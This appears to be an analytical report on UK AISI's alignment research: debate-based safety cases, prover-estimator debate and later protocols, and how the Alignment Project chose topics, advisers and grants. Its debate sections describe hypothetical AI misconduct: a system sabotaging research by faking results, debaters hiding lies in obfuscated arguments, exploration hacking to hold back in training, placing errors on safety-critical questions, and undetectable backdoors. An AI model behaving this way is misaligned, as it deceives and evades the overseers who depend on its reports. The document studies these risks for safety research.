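The team's main example is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods that help people judge AI work too complex for them to check unaided. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

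*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the second narrows its objection to a single call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program runs a different version. The human judge then only has to check a version number.

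Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge needs to read very little of a suitably designed debate. The debaters keep narrowing the dispute, so the judge can ignore nearly everything outside it. For a calculation that takes a circuit of a million logic gates, reading about 23 bits is enough.

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system to do AI research in a sealed data centre. Staff send in a question, the system works for 12 hours on what would take a person one or two weeks, and it sends back a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. To rule that out, the company would have to defend four claims:

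- training has taught the system to play the debate game well;
- a system that plays the game well gives correct answers nearly all the time;
- its error rate stays low once the company starts using it;
- the remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.

The team put honesty at the top of the argument because many routes to serious harm involve deception, and because people could ask an honest system whether a plan is dangerous. It also thought honesty was easier to define than other parts of alignment. But Buhl and colleagues define it as giving correct answers, and an honest adviser can be wrong. The team listed finding a better definition among its open problems. The existing theorems guarantee nothing about questions whose answers debate can't establish, but a good definition of honesty might at least ensure that the system gives its real best guess.

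For the second claim, the team wanted an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a process will meet some standard if it gets enough resources, such as training time, model capacity and reliable human judgement. It is like the theorem that the average of a random sample approaches the true average as the sample grows. A pollster can learn from that theorem that enough interviews will give an accurate average, but not whether 500 are enough.

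Jacob Pfau, a member of the team, explained the choice in a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. He said that tests on today's models cannot cover every case in advance, and that a full proof that a particular model always behaves seems too hard. An asymptotic guarantee is a middle option. Mathematicians prove that the system is honest once training has settled, and experimenters look for evidence that it has settled.

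### Obfuscated arguments

A liar can sometimes win a debate by making an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain this with an example from Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who described the problem in 2020. The example uses a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them.

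Suppose the dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides all the candidates for the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true. The honest debater knows that one is false, but it can only guess which. When it picks a range, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten again. After six rounds, the honest debater has a one in a million chance of having picked the range that contains the factor every time. Otherwise the judge checks a true claim, and the dishonest debater wins.

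Barnes found obfuscated arguments in practice as well as in theory. A training process that rewarded them would teach AI systems to hide lies in complex arguments, so Buhl and colleagues treat obfuscation as the main threat to the second claim.

Their proposed remedy was prover-estimator debate, a new set of rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a month after the sketch. One system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and earns a reward if it is right. In the example, the estimator can give every range a 10% chance of containing the factor. The prover does not know where the factor is either, so it cannot show that any estimate is far off, and its lie earns almost nothing.

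However, an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many of its claims. The protocol is therefore useful only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability *p* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × *p* of changing.

For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. If only 50 out of 99 studies are favourable, one bad study overturns the conclusion and ρ is 50. Chains of logic are even less stable. A single false step ruins them, so a chain of 100 steps has a ρ of 100. When an argument is unstable, the protocol errs on the side of rejecting it. This is safe, but a system that could not defend many of its correct answers would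 be of little use to a company.

### Systems that hold back in training

The first of the four claims has a different weakness, because training by reward can only reinforce behaviour a system tries. If a system never uses a certain strong counterargument, perhaps because it would reveal something the system is hiding, training cannot reinforce it. The scores level off, and developers conclude that the system has learned to play as well as it can. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

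A proof about the best way to play a game does not help if the system avoids playing that way. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that a system is not passing up large rewards, but they admit they do not know how to get them. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's rewards do not fall much, it was probably not holding back. Another is to collect many answers from a trusted model, pick the best, and use it to estimate how well a fully trained system should do.

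Stating the problem this way helps researchers because they only need to know whether the system could have earned more reward, and do not have to define scheming or look for it directly. The importance of the problem is less certain. Buhl and colleagues call it "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main way training could end up in the wrong place, and they left the box for evidence blank. They used their method to find where the argument needed support, but relied on their own judgement about what was most likely to break it.

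### Why 99.9% may not be enough

Even if someone closed both gaps, the guarantee would cover only a fraction 1 − ε of the system's answers, where ε is a small error rate. At ε = 0.001, a million answers would contain a thousand failures. Standard learning theory treats those failures as random, but the team warned that a sufficiently advanced system might choose which answers to get wrong.

Suppose 2,000 of the million answers concern whether the company's next model is safe to release. If errors were random, about two of these answers would be wrong. A system that made all its errors on this subject could get 1,000 of the 2,000 wrong and still have an overall success rate of 99.9%.

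The theorem for prover-estimator debate gives a weaker guarantee, a success rate above 1 − 5ε, so at ε = 0.001 up to 5,000 of the million answers could be wrong. It also applies only if nearly every question has a stable argument. With ρ = 4 and arguments five levels deep, the proof allows about one exception in four million questions. Real research questions are unlikely to meet that condition, though a method can work better in practice than its proof guarantees.

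In their fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues address the danger of well-placed errors by assuming that every error is as harmful as it could be, then arguing that a single session contains too few to matter. A system that takes 10,000 actions in a session with an error rate of 0.001 will take about ten bad ones. If faking a convincing paper would take 50, the system cannot succeed in one session, and the reset is meant to stop it from continuing the next day. This reasoning fails for jobs where one bad action is enough, and Buhl and colleagues concede that it will probably not cover the most dangerous systems.

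### From a gap in the sketch to a question for applicants

Stability is the easiest gap to trace from the sketch to the Alignment Project. Buhl and colleagues needed to show that small errors in a debate would not change its outcome. They did not know how, so they left another evidence box blank and listed finding protocols that do not require stability as an open problem.

The Alignment Project then described the gap to outside researchers in the terms of their own field. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the project's list of research priorities, asks whether prover-estimator debate uses the right definition of stability and whether there is a better one. It also asks for theorems that turn unstable arguments into stable ones, much as error correction lets engineers build reliable computers from unreliable parts. A theorist can start on either question without first forming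 a view on AI risk.

The definition AISI had asked about turned out to be wrong. It used conditional probabilities where it should have used each claim's overall probability of being wrong, and this caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three theorists at American universities, found the error, fixed it and became co-authors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the correction in the July 2026 version of their paper. AISI had built its questions around the protocol the year before, so anyone who worked from the original proof started from a faulty theorem. But the questions were public and precise enough for outsiders to find the error.

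The same three theorists and Brown-Cohen went further in October 2026 with *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In its protocol, one debater breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other debater can win at once by showing that the argument is too unstable. Otherwise it picks a claim at random, favouring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that claim. In the drug example, it would pick one of the favourable studies. If the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of those studies are bad, so it has at least a one in four chance of picking a bad one.

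Over five levels, the chance that a single run catches a liar falls to about one in a thousand, so the debaters have to repeat the process. About 4,700 runs, each ending in one human judgement, would catch a liar 99% of the time. If each claim rested on 99 others, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements. The new protocol is also safer than its predecessor, because honesty is the best strategy on every question rather than only on average.

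Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can ask people for verdicts but cannot use any knowledge of how they reach them. At least in this setting, that rules out one hope in the sketch, that a protocol could efficiently settle questions whose best available arguments are all unstable. It may still be possible to find a stable argument where people currently know only an unstable one, so the question about error correction remains open.

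Li and Xun acknowledge funding from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and the US National Science Foundation, but not from AISI. This suggests that publishing its questions can be enough for a funder to get good work on them, although Brown-Cohen had worked with AISI's team from the beginning and did not need a public list to learn what it wanted.

UK AISI asks for a debate protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking. The new protocols do not meet this request, because their proofs concern the best way to play, not whether training will find it. Li and colleagues expect their game to be easier to train on, which would help with ordinary failures to learn but probably not with a system that holds back on purpose.

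### Researchers who dropped debate

Some outside researchers accepted AISI's problem but rejected debate as the solution. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that debate depends on the assumptions that two AI systems are equally capable and that one of them tells the truth. They are especially worried by the second, because people most need oversight when they can't trust any of the systems. They designed protocols in which a person questions a single system that may be lying.

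Kalai and Xi then improved on this with two other cryptographers in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), partly funded by a grant from the Alignment Project. Their method relies on a developer's ability to save an AI system's state and restore it later. The checker asks a question, rewinds the system and asks another. The system has no memory of the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first.

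In Guan and colleagues' largest test, a majority vote over millions of guesses about a handwritten digit, the checker needed about 80 guesses instead of 67 million. But they acknowledge that, for such a simple task, the checker could have estimated the result just as well by sampling guesses without help. The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but provides little evidence about whether it would help with real research.

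These grantees were free to abandon debate, which is evidence against the concern that AISI would fund only its own preferred approach. But both papers still quote the AISI team's rule that a proof is relevant to AI safety only if it holds for computations that consult something nobody can look inside, such as human judgement, and they treat this rule as a requirement for their own protocols.

### How much depends on the choice of debate

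The method's first step is to choose an alignment approach to write a safety argument for, but it offers no way to make that choice. Buhl and colleagues name two alternatives to debate but do not compare them. Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist and a co-author of the sketch, had helped to invent debate seven years earlier. He knew its weaknesses as well as anyone, so he was well suited to write the sketch, but his role in inventing debate made him a poor person to decide alone whether it deserved one. AISI has not said how the team chose debate.

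The first critical commenter on the team's post did not expect debate to work out, but was glad that the team had still arrived at problems that would be broadly useful. The team agreed that some of the results should not depend on debate. It added that the exercise had persuaded it that exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than it had thought. It found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable.

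Pfau makes the stronger claim that the same problems would appear if another oversight method replaced debate. The work of Chen and colleagues partly supports this. They dropped debate but still had to assume that a few wrong human answers would not change the result, an assumption close to stability. Exploration hacking would threaten almost any method that trains systems by reward. But UK AISI also invites theorists to remove a factor of 2 raised to the number of smaller claims from the computation that prover-estimator debate requires, and that problem matters only to people who want to use that protocol.

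Other critics object to assumptions that every version of the sketch would share. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes less from faster computation than from having learned things they have not. Buhl and colleagues had partly anticipated this difficulty, noting that some truths may be knowable only through instincts built from many examples, and that research taste could be one of them. A complexity theorist who receives the problem as a question about computation might never encounter this difficulty.

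The choice of honesty as the top claim is also open to dispute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules honestly and still disclose information it should not. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases have drifted away from practice in the industries that inspired them, where engineers use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life. A team that began with a list of hazards rather than a training technique would probably have found different gaps.

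The commenter also said that the team's list was missing problems involving ideas too vague to define before applying them. "Systematic human error" might be one such idea, because in a detailed enough model of people every error is systematic. The commenter suggested that researchers study how AI systems could learn such ideas safely instead of trying to formalise them. The team replied that it did not need a full theory of human error. It would assume that people are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions, and look for a protocol that reports uncertainty whenever errors on that fraction could change the answer. It admitted that this was still a big assumption. The team explained how to make this problem precise, but did not really answer the suggestion that some problems should stay imprecise for now.

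Experiments could settle part of the dispute, but the results so far are mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate made systems less likely to earn rewards by cheating, but left to future work the tasks that lack automatic scoring, where people most need the help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) poses a problem for the sketch, because Buhl and colleagues plan to replace most human judges with an AI model that imitates them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

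## July 2025: what the Alignment Project asked for, and which outside experts shaped it

On 30 July 2025, twelve weeks after its alignment team explained how it looked for research problems, AISI opened the Alignment Project, a fund to pay outsiders to solve them. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), the fund had over £15 million, nearly four times as much as the first phase of the systemic safety grants. The government also named nine partners and seven expert advisers. AISI had credited hardly any outside researchers in its May agenda, so the fund offers a better chance to see how much outsiders influence what AISI funds.

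### The terms of the call

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), and the partners could give more. Both earlier schemes had capped grants at £200,000. The fund could pay for 15 projects at £1 million each. Universities, non-profits and companies from any country could apply, a wider range of applicants than in the earlier schemes.

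Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offered up to £5 million in computing credits for experiments that most universities could not afford. The government did not make clear whether the credits were part of the £15 million. Companies could also receive venture capital from private investors, who would buy a stake in them. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) said the institute would explain later how the investments would work. It also said that each funding source might have its own rules on publishing results, and that companies with private investors might have commercial information to protect. Some of the research might therefore stay private.

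Every proposal had to address one of two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt them.

Applicants had six weeks to send an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve. AISI welcomed people who were only beginning to explore the subject, but staff told someone who asked about career changers that they were less likely to be approved without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. Someone with a strong record in cryptography could probably meet that standard, but a programmer with a good idea and no publications might struggle.

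AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last 4 to 6 months, and that projects in the fund as a whole last 6 to 24 months. The shorter period may reflect the government's financial year, which ends in March. It suits experiments on existing models better than new theory, since nobody can guarantee proving a theorem in that time. A researcher whose project needed two years would have done better to seek funding from one of the other partners.

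### Eleven disciplines

AISI's researchers wanted people from other fields to be able to start from what they already knew, so they sorted their questions by discipline. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (2025) has eleven sections, which run roughly from theory to experiment:

- information theory and cryptography;
- computational complexity theory;
- economic theory and game theory;
- probabilistic methods;
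- learning theory, which studies how and when systems learn from data;
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning, or training by reward;
- cognitive science;
- interpretability;
- benchmark design and evaluation;
- methods for post-training and elicitation, which adjust a trained model or draw out what it can do;
- AI control.

One question in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* starts from a 2015 result that a fixed share of the profits is the best contract to offer someone when you don't know everything they can do. Suppose a shop owner pays a manager 25% of the profits, and knows that the manager could run the shop in the usual way and make £40,000, keeping £10,000. The manager may also have options that the owner has never thought of. Leaving aside how much effort each option takes, the manager will choose one of these only if it pays at least £10,000, so the profit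 must be at least £40,000 and the owner must get at least £30,000.

The result assumes that none of the unknown options could severely harm the owner. That is a poor assumption about a powerful AI system, which might be capable of sabotage. AISI therefore asks economists to find the best arrangement when lowering the chance of harm makes the system less useful.

The problems in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* concern the people whose ratings companies use to train models. Suppose three people judge a medical answer. Two think it is wrong but are only 55% confident, and the third is 95% confident that it is right. A majority vote would reject the answer, but if the three judge independently and their confidence is accurate, it has about a 93% chance of being right. AISI asks whether weighting ratings by confidence would improve alignment, and suggests giving less weight to people whose confidence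 is a poor guide to their accuracy.

When a company trains a finished model further for a new purpose, the extra training can weaken the safety rules the model learned earlier. In *Learning Theory*, UK AISI asks how quickly models forget these rules and whether mathematicians can prove an upper limit on the rate.

The Alignment Project gave interpretability its own section, although the May agenda had treated it mainly as a tool for other problems. The first topic in UK AISI's *Interpretability* is how to tell when an AI system is lying and how to argue that a method developed on current models will work on future ones.

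The call was more directed than the systemic safety grants, but applicants did not have to answer a question from the list. AISI said it was open to other innovative topics relevant to AI safety, had no preference between theory and experiments, and would accept non-technical work that fitted its priorities. However, the application form required everyone to choose the research area closest to their proposal and asked why the problem mattered to AISI's priorities. Someone who thought AISI had missed the main problem could apply, but had to present the idea as part of AISI's list.

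### What AISI thought other people had neglected

When AISI's researchers posted the list on research forums, they wrote that they had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". They left this sentence off the fund's website.

A government funder has good reason to look for neglected areas, because public money may only replace private money where philanthropists and companies already pay for the research. But AISI gave no evidence of neglect, such as the number of researchers in each area or how much other funders spent there. The description of neglect fits economic theory better than interpretability or benchmark design, which already employed many people at universities and AI companies.

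In August 2025, Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, told users of the proof-checking software Lean that a core theme of the Alignment Project was to get more experts in theory working on safety (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). He named complexity theory, the mathematics of how systems learn, and software verification, and wanted people who had never worked on safety.

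This was largely the plan his colleagues had announced in May, when the AI Security Institute's alignment team said it aimed to "conduct and fund theory research" in complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. All three became sections of the July list. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* (2025), written by an outside reader, called the list "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

The level of detail also reflects the team's interests. The section on complexity theory lists ten problems about debate, which UK AISI calls one of the most promising oversight methods. The section ends with a topic called "Moonshots", for entirely different ways to build advanced AI safely. AISI says it is "very uncertain about whether existing approaches will be successful", but it gives no specific problems for this topic, only three reading suggestions.

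The AI Security Institute (AISI) warned applicants not to treat the detail given to a research area as a sign of its importance. It said its staff and their collaborators had worked on some areas more than others, and promised to even out the list in future versions. This explanation is plausible, but the imbalance could still affect who applied. A theorist can start immediately on one of the ten debate problems, whereas someone with a moonshot first has to define the problem and convince AISI that it is a good one.

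Debate also appears in the sections on economics, cognitive science and learning theory, where the answers to some questions could count against it. AISI asks economists which assumptions would make debate fail, and asks psychologists to test prover-estimator debate on people, which nobody had yet done.

Irving was also openly uncertain about what kind of problem alignment is. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* (2025), based on a talk he gave that October, suggests that it might be a security problem, in which developers have to defend against the system they are training. Or it might be more like navigation, in which they have to steer training towards one of the regions where systems behave well. Proofs about the worst case matter most if alignment is a security problem, while a better theory of training would help more if it is like navigation. AISI's list included a long section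 on learning theory, so it did not depend entirely on alignment being a security problem.

For other ideas, AISI referred applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. These lists widened the choice of topics, but they all came from organisations with ties to the project. Anthropic was a partner, and a Google DeepMind researcher and Redwood's chief executive were advisers. AISI may have chosen the three simply because they are obvious places to look for research ideas.

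### Who wrote the list

The sections are unsigned on the fund's website, but AISI's researchers also posted them on the Alignment Forum with bylines. Benjamin Hilton, AISI's head of alignment, is an author of the introduction and the sections on probabilistic methods, reinforcement learning, benchmarks, and post-training. *Research Areas in Learning Theory (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (2025) was posted under Edmund Lau's name, and several of its questions build on Lau's method for measuring a neural network's complexity.

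Outsiders clearly helped to write the section on AI control, the field concerned with the first of the fund's two broad questions. *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) has five authors, including Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and was one of the fund's advisers, and Julian Stastny, whom MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists as a member of Redwood's technical staff. Redwood was an obvious choice because, according to its own *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, it introduced the field.

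At least two of the five authors therefore worked for an organisation that could apply for the money, an overlap that readers could see from the published bylines. AISI's guidance did not bar Redwood, or any other adviser's employer, from seeking a grant. Staff said they would consider conflicts of interest when reviewing applications, but by then the topics were fixed. A company that helped a government department specify a contract would normally face questions if it then bid for the work. Research funders are often more relaxed because the people who know a small field well usually work in it.

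Shlegeris appears to be the only adviser with a byline on the list. Others may have commented on drafts or suggested questions, and AISI's mention of "collaborators" implies that some outsiders contributed without a byline. AISI has not said who they were or what they changed.

### The partners and their money

The public bodies among the founding partners were UKRI, ARIA and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which took part with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The companies were AWS and Anthropic. The charities and investors included the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, and the Safe AI Fund, which is run by a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator.

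The government gave a figure only for AWS's contribution, £5 million in credits. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) reported that Anthropic would also provide computing. When applicants asked who was ultimately paying, AISI replied that a coalition funded the programme and that DSIT funded AISI. It gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money, if any, came from a research council and fell under the minister's Haldane duty. Charlotte Deane, the head of EPSRC, spoke of coordinating efforts with AISI but did not mention a sum.

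Each partner could review and score applications by its own criteria, which was the only documented way the partners could influence grants. AISI published no rules for settling disagreements between them, and no record of whether they voted on the research list or saw it before publication. The clearest sign of a shared preference came from Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, who was particularly excited about developing a "mathematically rigorous understanding" of advanced AI, which would complement ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. That matches the theoretical half of AISI's list, but AISI's team had announced the same interest in May, so ARIA may have joined because it liked the plan.

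Anthropic was in a more awkward position because it was helping to pay for research on making systems like its own safe, and some of that research could produce unwelcome results about its models. The government and the charities could balance its influence, but it is hard to judge by how much without knowing the funders' contributions or the voting rules.

The Alignment Project's £15 million (about $20 million) was a lot of money for a field as small as alignment. By Transformer's count, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area and also Transformer's main funder, had supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the previous year. The comparison is rough because the $12 million covers one year of grants, while the Alignment Project's projects could run for two. ARIA's £59 million programme was much larger but supported a single approach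 to AI safety.

The outside reader who found the list theoretical thought that £15 million was not huge, and presumably less than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in a year. That could be right, but AI safety also includes policy work and training. Within technical alignment, AISI and its partners had very quickly become one of the largest sources of grants, which gave researchers who had never planned to work with the UK government a reason to read its list.

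### The seven advisers

The government called the advisers an "advisory board", while UK AISI's guidance for applicants called them a team. UK AISI wrote on the fund's website that the advisers "will guide the direction and research focus" of the project, and published a statement of support from each.

| Adviser | Post | Emphasis of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal and Mila, an AI research institute | Keeping powerful systems controllable and in line with human values |
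| Shafi Goldwasser | Simons Institute, University of California, Berkeley | Provable guarantees, because AI is an attractive target for attackers |
| Zico Kolter | Head of machine learning, Carnegie Mellon University | Making the aims of alignment concrete |
| Sydney Levine | Google DeepMind | Rigour and caution, and what alignment could teach people about themselves |
| Andrea Lincoln | Computer science, Boston University | Provable guarantees, because a solution must survive optimisation pressure |
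| Marcelo Mattar | Psychology and neural science, New York University | What cognitive science can contribute |
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research | Finding out how severe the risks are, and reducing them |

The advisers cover much of the list. Goldwasser is a cryptographer, and Lincoln works on complexity theory. Mattar and Levine know about human judgement, and Bengio and Kolter know about machine learning. None is an economist, although economics has its own section.

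AISI does not appear to have published terms of reference for the advisers that would show whether they meet, can add or remove topics, are paid, or must declare an interest when a colleague applies. AISI named them on the day the list went online and described their guidance in the future tense. They may have read drafts beforehand, or AISI may have intended them to influence later versions. When AISI described how it would review applications, it mentioned its own staff, an assessment panel, a selection board and the partners, but not the advisers. A year later, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* still advertised a "world-leading expert advisory board" without saying what the board had done.

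The public statements reveal little about the experts' independence, since a fund wouldn't print criticism on its own launch page. But Goldwasser and Lincoln went beyond general support. Both praised "approaches that seek to get provable guarantees of alignment" and named the Alignment Project as an example. Their statements share so much wording that probably either one adapted the other's or AISI supplied a draft. Lincoln added that she supported AISI's efforts to produce such guarantees. The other five didn't mention provable guarantees.

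Goldwasser and Lincoln also described the fund differently from AISI. AISI had told applicants it had no preference between theory and experiments, but an experimentalist who read Goldwasser's and Lincoln's statements might reasonably have wondered whether that was true.

### Expertise or agreement

Work by at least three advisers appears in the topics. Shlegeris co-wrote one section. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* covers "scientist AI", Bengio's proposal for systems that explain the world and track their own uncertainty instead of pursuing goals. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* calls a 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues "seminal" and bases a question on it.

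That paper is about backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when it receives a secret trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect in a reasonable amount of time. But one of their methods works only for networks with a special mathematical structure, so AISI asks whether a more general method exists. If it does, inspecting a finished model may never be enough to prove it safe, and AISI would want to know that before paying for better inspection tools.

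AISI probably could not have written a good section on backdoors without citing Goldwasser, or one on control without citing Shlegeris, whether or not they were advisers. In a young field, a funder that avoided everyone with a stake in the topics would have to take advice from people who knew less. Famous advisers also help with recruitment, which was one of the project's main aims. A complexity theorist who had never thought about AI risk might ignore a funding call from a government department but read one that Goldwasser had endorsed.

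The advisers don't all favour the same solution. Bengio wants to build a different kind of AI system, while AISI's own team started from debate, a way to supervise the existing kind. AISI asks whether its results on debate have counterparts in Bengio's approach. A board made up only of debate researchers would probably have produced a narrower list.

The seven advisers, unsurprisingly, all believe that technical research on alignment is urgent and that this fund was a good way to support it. That shared belief limits the mistakes they are likely to notice. Goldwasser could tell AISI that a question about backdoors was badly posed, but it is less clear who would have raised the broader objections that critics made to the debate sketch. For example, AISI named nobody from the industries that inspired its safety cases.

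Several advisers also had ties to the companies whose systems the research concerns. Levine worked at Google DeepMind, and Transformer pointed out that Kolter sat on OpenAI's board. The government listed only Kolter's university post. That omission became more important when OpenAI joined the coalition in February 2026, which the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The ties make it more important to know what the advisers were asked, which AISI has not published. They don't show that anyone gave bad advice, and people inside the companies know things about the most advanced models that academics don't.

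Based on the public record, the seven advisers had less power than the outside panel for the systemic safety grants. AISI has published nothing that gives the advisers a way to block a topic or a grant, or to publish a disagreement. They could resign, which would embarrass AISI, but that is a drastic way to object to a research question.

Chen, Li and Xun, theorists with no announced role in the project, found the error in the prover-estimator proof. Their finding is the best-documented correction to the work behind the list.

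## September 2025 to February 2026: how 800 applications became 60 grants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped taking applications to the Alignment Project on 10 September 2025. It had received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI's own staff rejected about 700 of them before the independent panel read any, leaving 101. In February 2026, AISI announced grants for 60 projects.

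### One application, stage by stage

Suppose a statistician at a university in Lisbon wants to measure failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to catch, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice once in ten million conversations. She starts with an expression of interest, which allows 500 words for the problem and her solution, 500 for the deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget. She also lists her team's five most relevant pieces of earlier research.

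Staff check that the applicant's university is eligible and financially sound. UK AISI's Research Sponsors then judge the quality of the expression of interest. AISI's alignment team offers to help researchers shape and carry out their projects, so the sponsors probably came from that team, which had written much of the list of research areas.

UK AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a sponsor who knew the subject. The sponsor advised on scope, methods, risks and budget, and checked the finished proposal before the applicant submitted it. UK AISI told applicants that this usually takes three weeks, and the timetable allowed four.

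A separate assessment panel then read each full proposal and made a recommendation, and a selection board decided whether to fund it. AISI kept sponsors off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias", the tendency to favour a proposal one has helped write. It also barred sponsors from telling applicants the result. AISI had published no such rule for the Challenge Fund.

If the statistician wins a grant, a sponsor follows her project, typically through monthly calls. AISI pays her university monthly in arrears, as long as the university reports on the agreed milestones. The fund's staff review her final report to check whether she delivered what she promised. AISI's staff choose which applications go forward, help improve the proposals and monitor the projects, while other people judge the full proposals.

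The panel's members may also work for AISI, which described the panel only as independent of the Research Sponsors. When AISI announced the results, it referred to "expert reviewers and a moderation board", but did not say whether the moderation board was the same as the selection board. It does not appear to have named the members of the panel or the board, or said how many came from outside government. For the systemic safety grants, it had named the panel's chair and said that the reviewers were outsiders.

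### Five criteria, all compulsory

UK AISI published five criteria in its guidance:

- relevance, which means that the research fits the fund's objectives and the applicant understands the problem;
- feasibility, which means clear aims and methods that are realistic for the time and money;
- innovation, which means going beyond small improvements to existing work;
- actionability, which means tangible results and a plan for getting them to people who can use them;
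- capacity, which means a team with the expertise and track record to deliver, and a reasonable budget.

A proposal had to pass all five criteria, so a brilliant idea could not make up for a weak plan, as it might have if the reviewers had added up scores. An applicant with a two in three chance of passing each criterion, independently of the others, would have only about a 13% chance of passing them all. In practice the criteria overlap, since a strong team usually writes a feasible plan.

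The rule is hardest on unusual ideas, such as the "moonshots" AISI had invited. A moonshot is innovative by definition, but nobody can be sure in advance whether it is feasible or what it will deliver. When applicants asked which criteria counted most, staff said the proposals most likely to be shortlisted would clearly show relevance, feasibility and practical impact, and also be sound and novel.

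The list of research areas affected two of the criteria. Under relevance, AISI particularly welcomed proposals that matched the list, and under actionability it asked for results "in line with the Research Priorities". An applicant with a good topic that wasn't on the list was eligible, but probably started at a disadvantage on both criteria.

UK AISI also told applicants that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". AISI did not publish those criteria or explain what would happen if a funder such as Anthropic disagreed with the panel about a proposal. Presumably a project that didn't interest one funder could still get money from another.

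### Nearly all the rejections came at the first stage

AISI shortlisted about 13% of the applications. AISI and its partners then funded 59% of the shortlist, or about 7.5% of all applications. The first stage accounted for 700 of the roughly 740 rejections.

The Alignment Project had a similar overall success rate to the systemic safety grants, but AISI's staff, rather than outsiders, drew up its shortlist. The panel could compare only the proposals the staff had let through. If the staff undervalued problems that are hard to define precisely, as a critic of the alignment team's method had suggested, the panel would have seen few such proposals and had little chance to correct the mistake.

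The staff also had little time. AISI planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September, a week after the deadline. That left five working days for more than 800 applications, each with up to 1,200 words in its three main answers, which could total nearly a million words. At 20 minutes per application, one person would need about 36 working days. Seven people doing nothing else could just about have finished on time if each application had only one reader. AISI had opened the call on 30 July and could have started reading earlier, but researchers often apply close to a deadline. By contrast, the panel had three to five weeks for what turned out to be 101 proposals.

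AISI has not said when it told applicants about the shortlist, so it may have taken longer than a week over it. AISI had promised final decisions between 5 and 19 November, but announced the awards on 19 February 2026, three months after the later date. Some winners knew sooner. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research centre in Tübingen, Germany, announced its grant on 10 February. Perhaps the panel needed more time, or the partners were slow to agree who would pay for what. AISI may also have saved the news for the AI Impact Summit in India, where ministers presented it.

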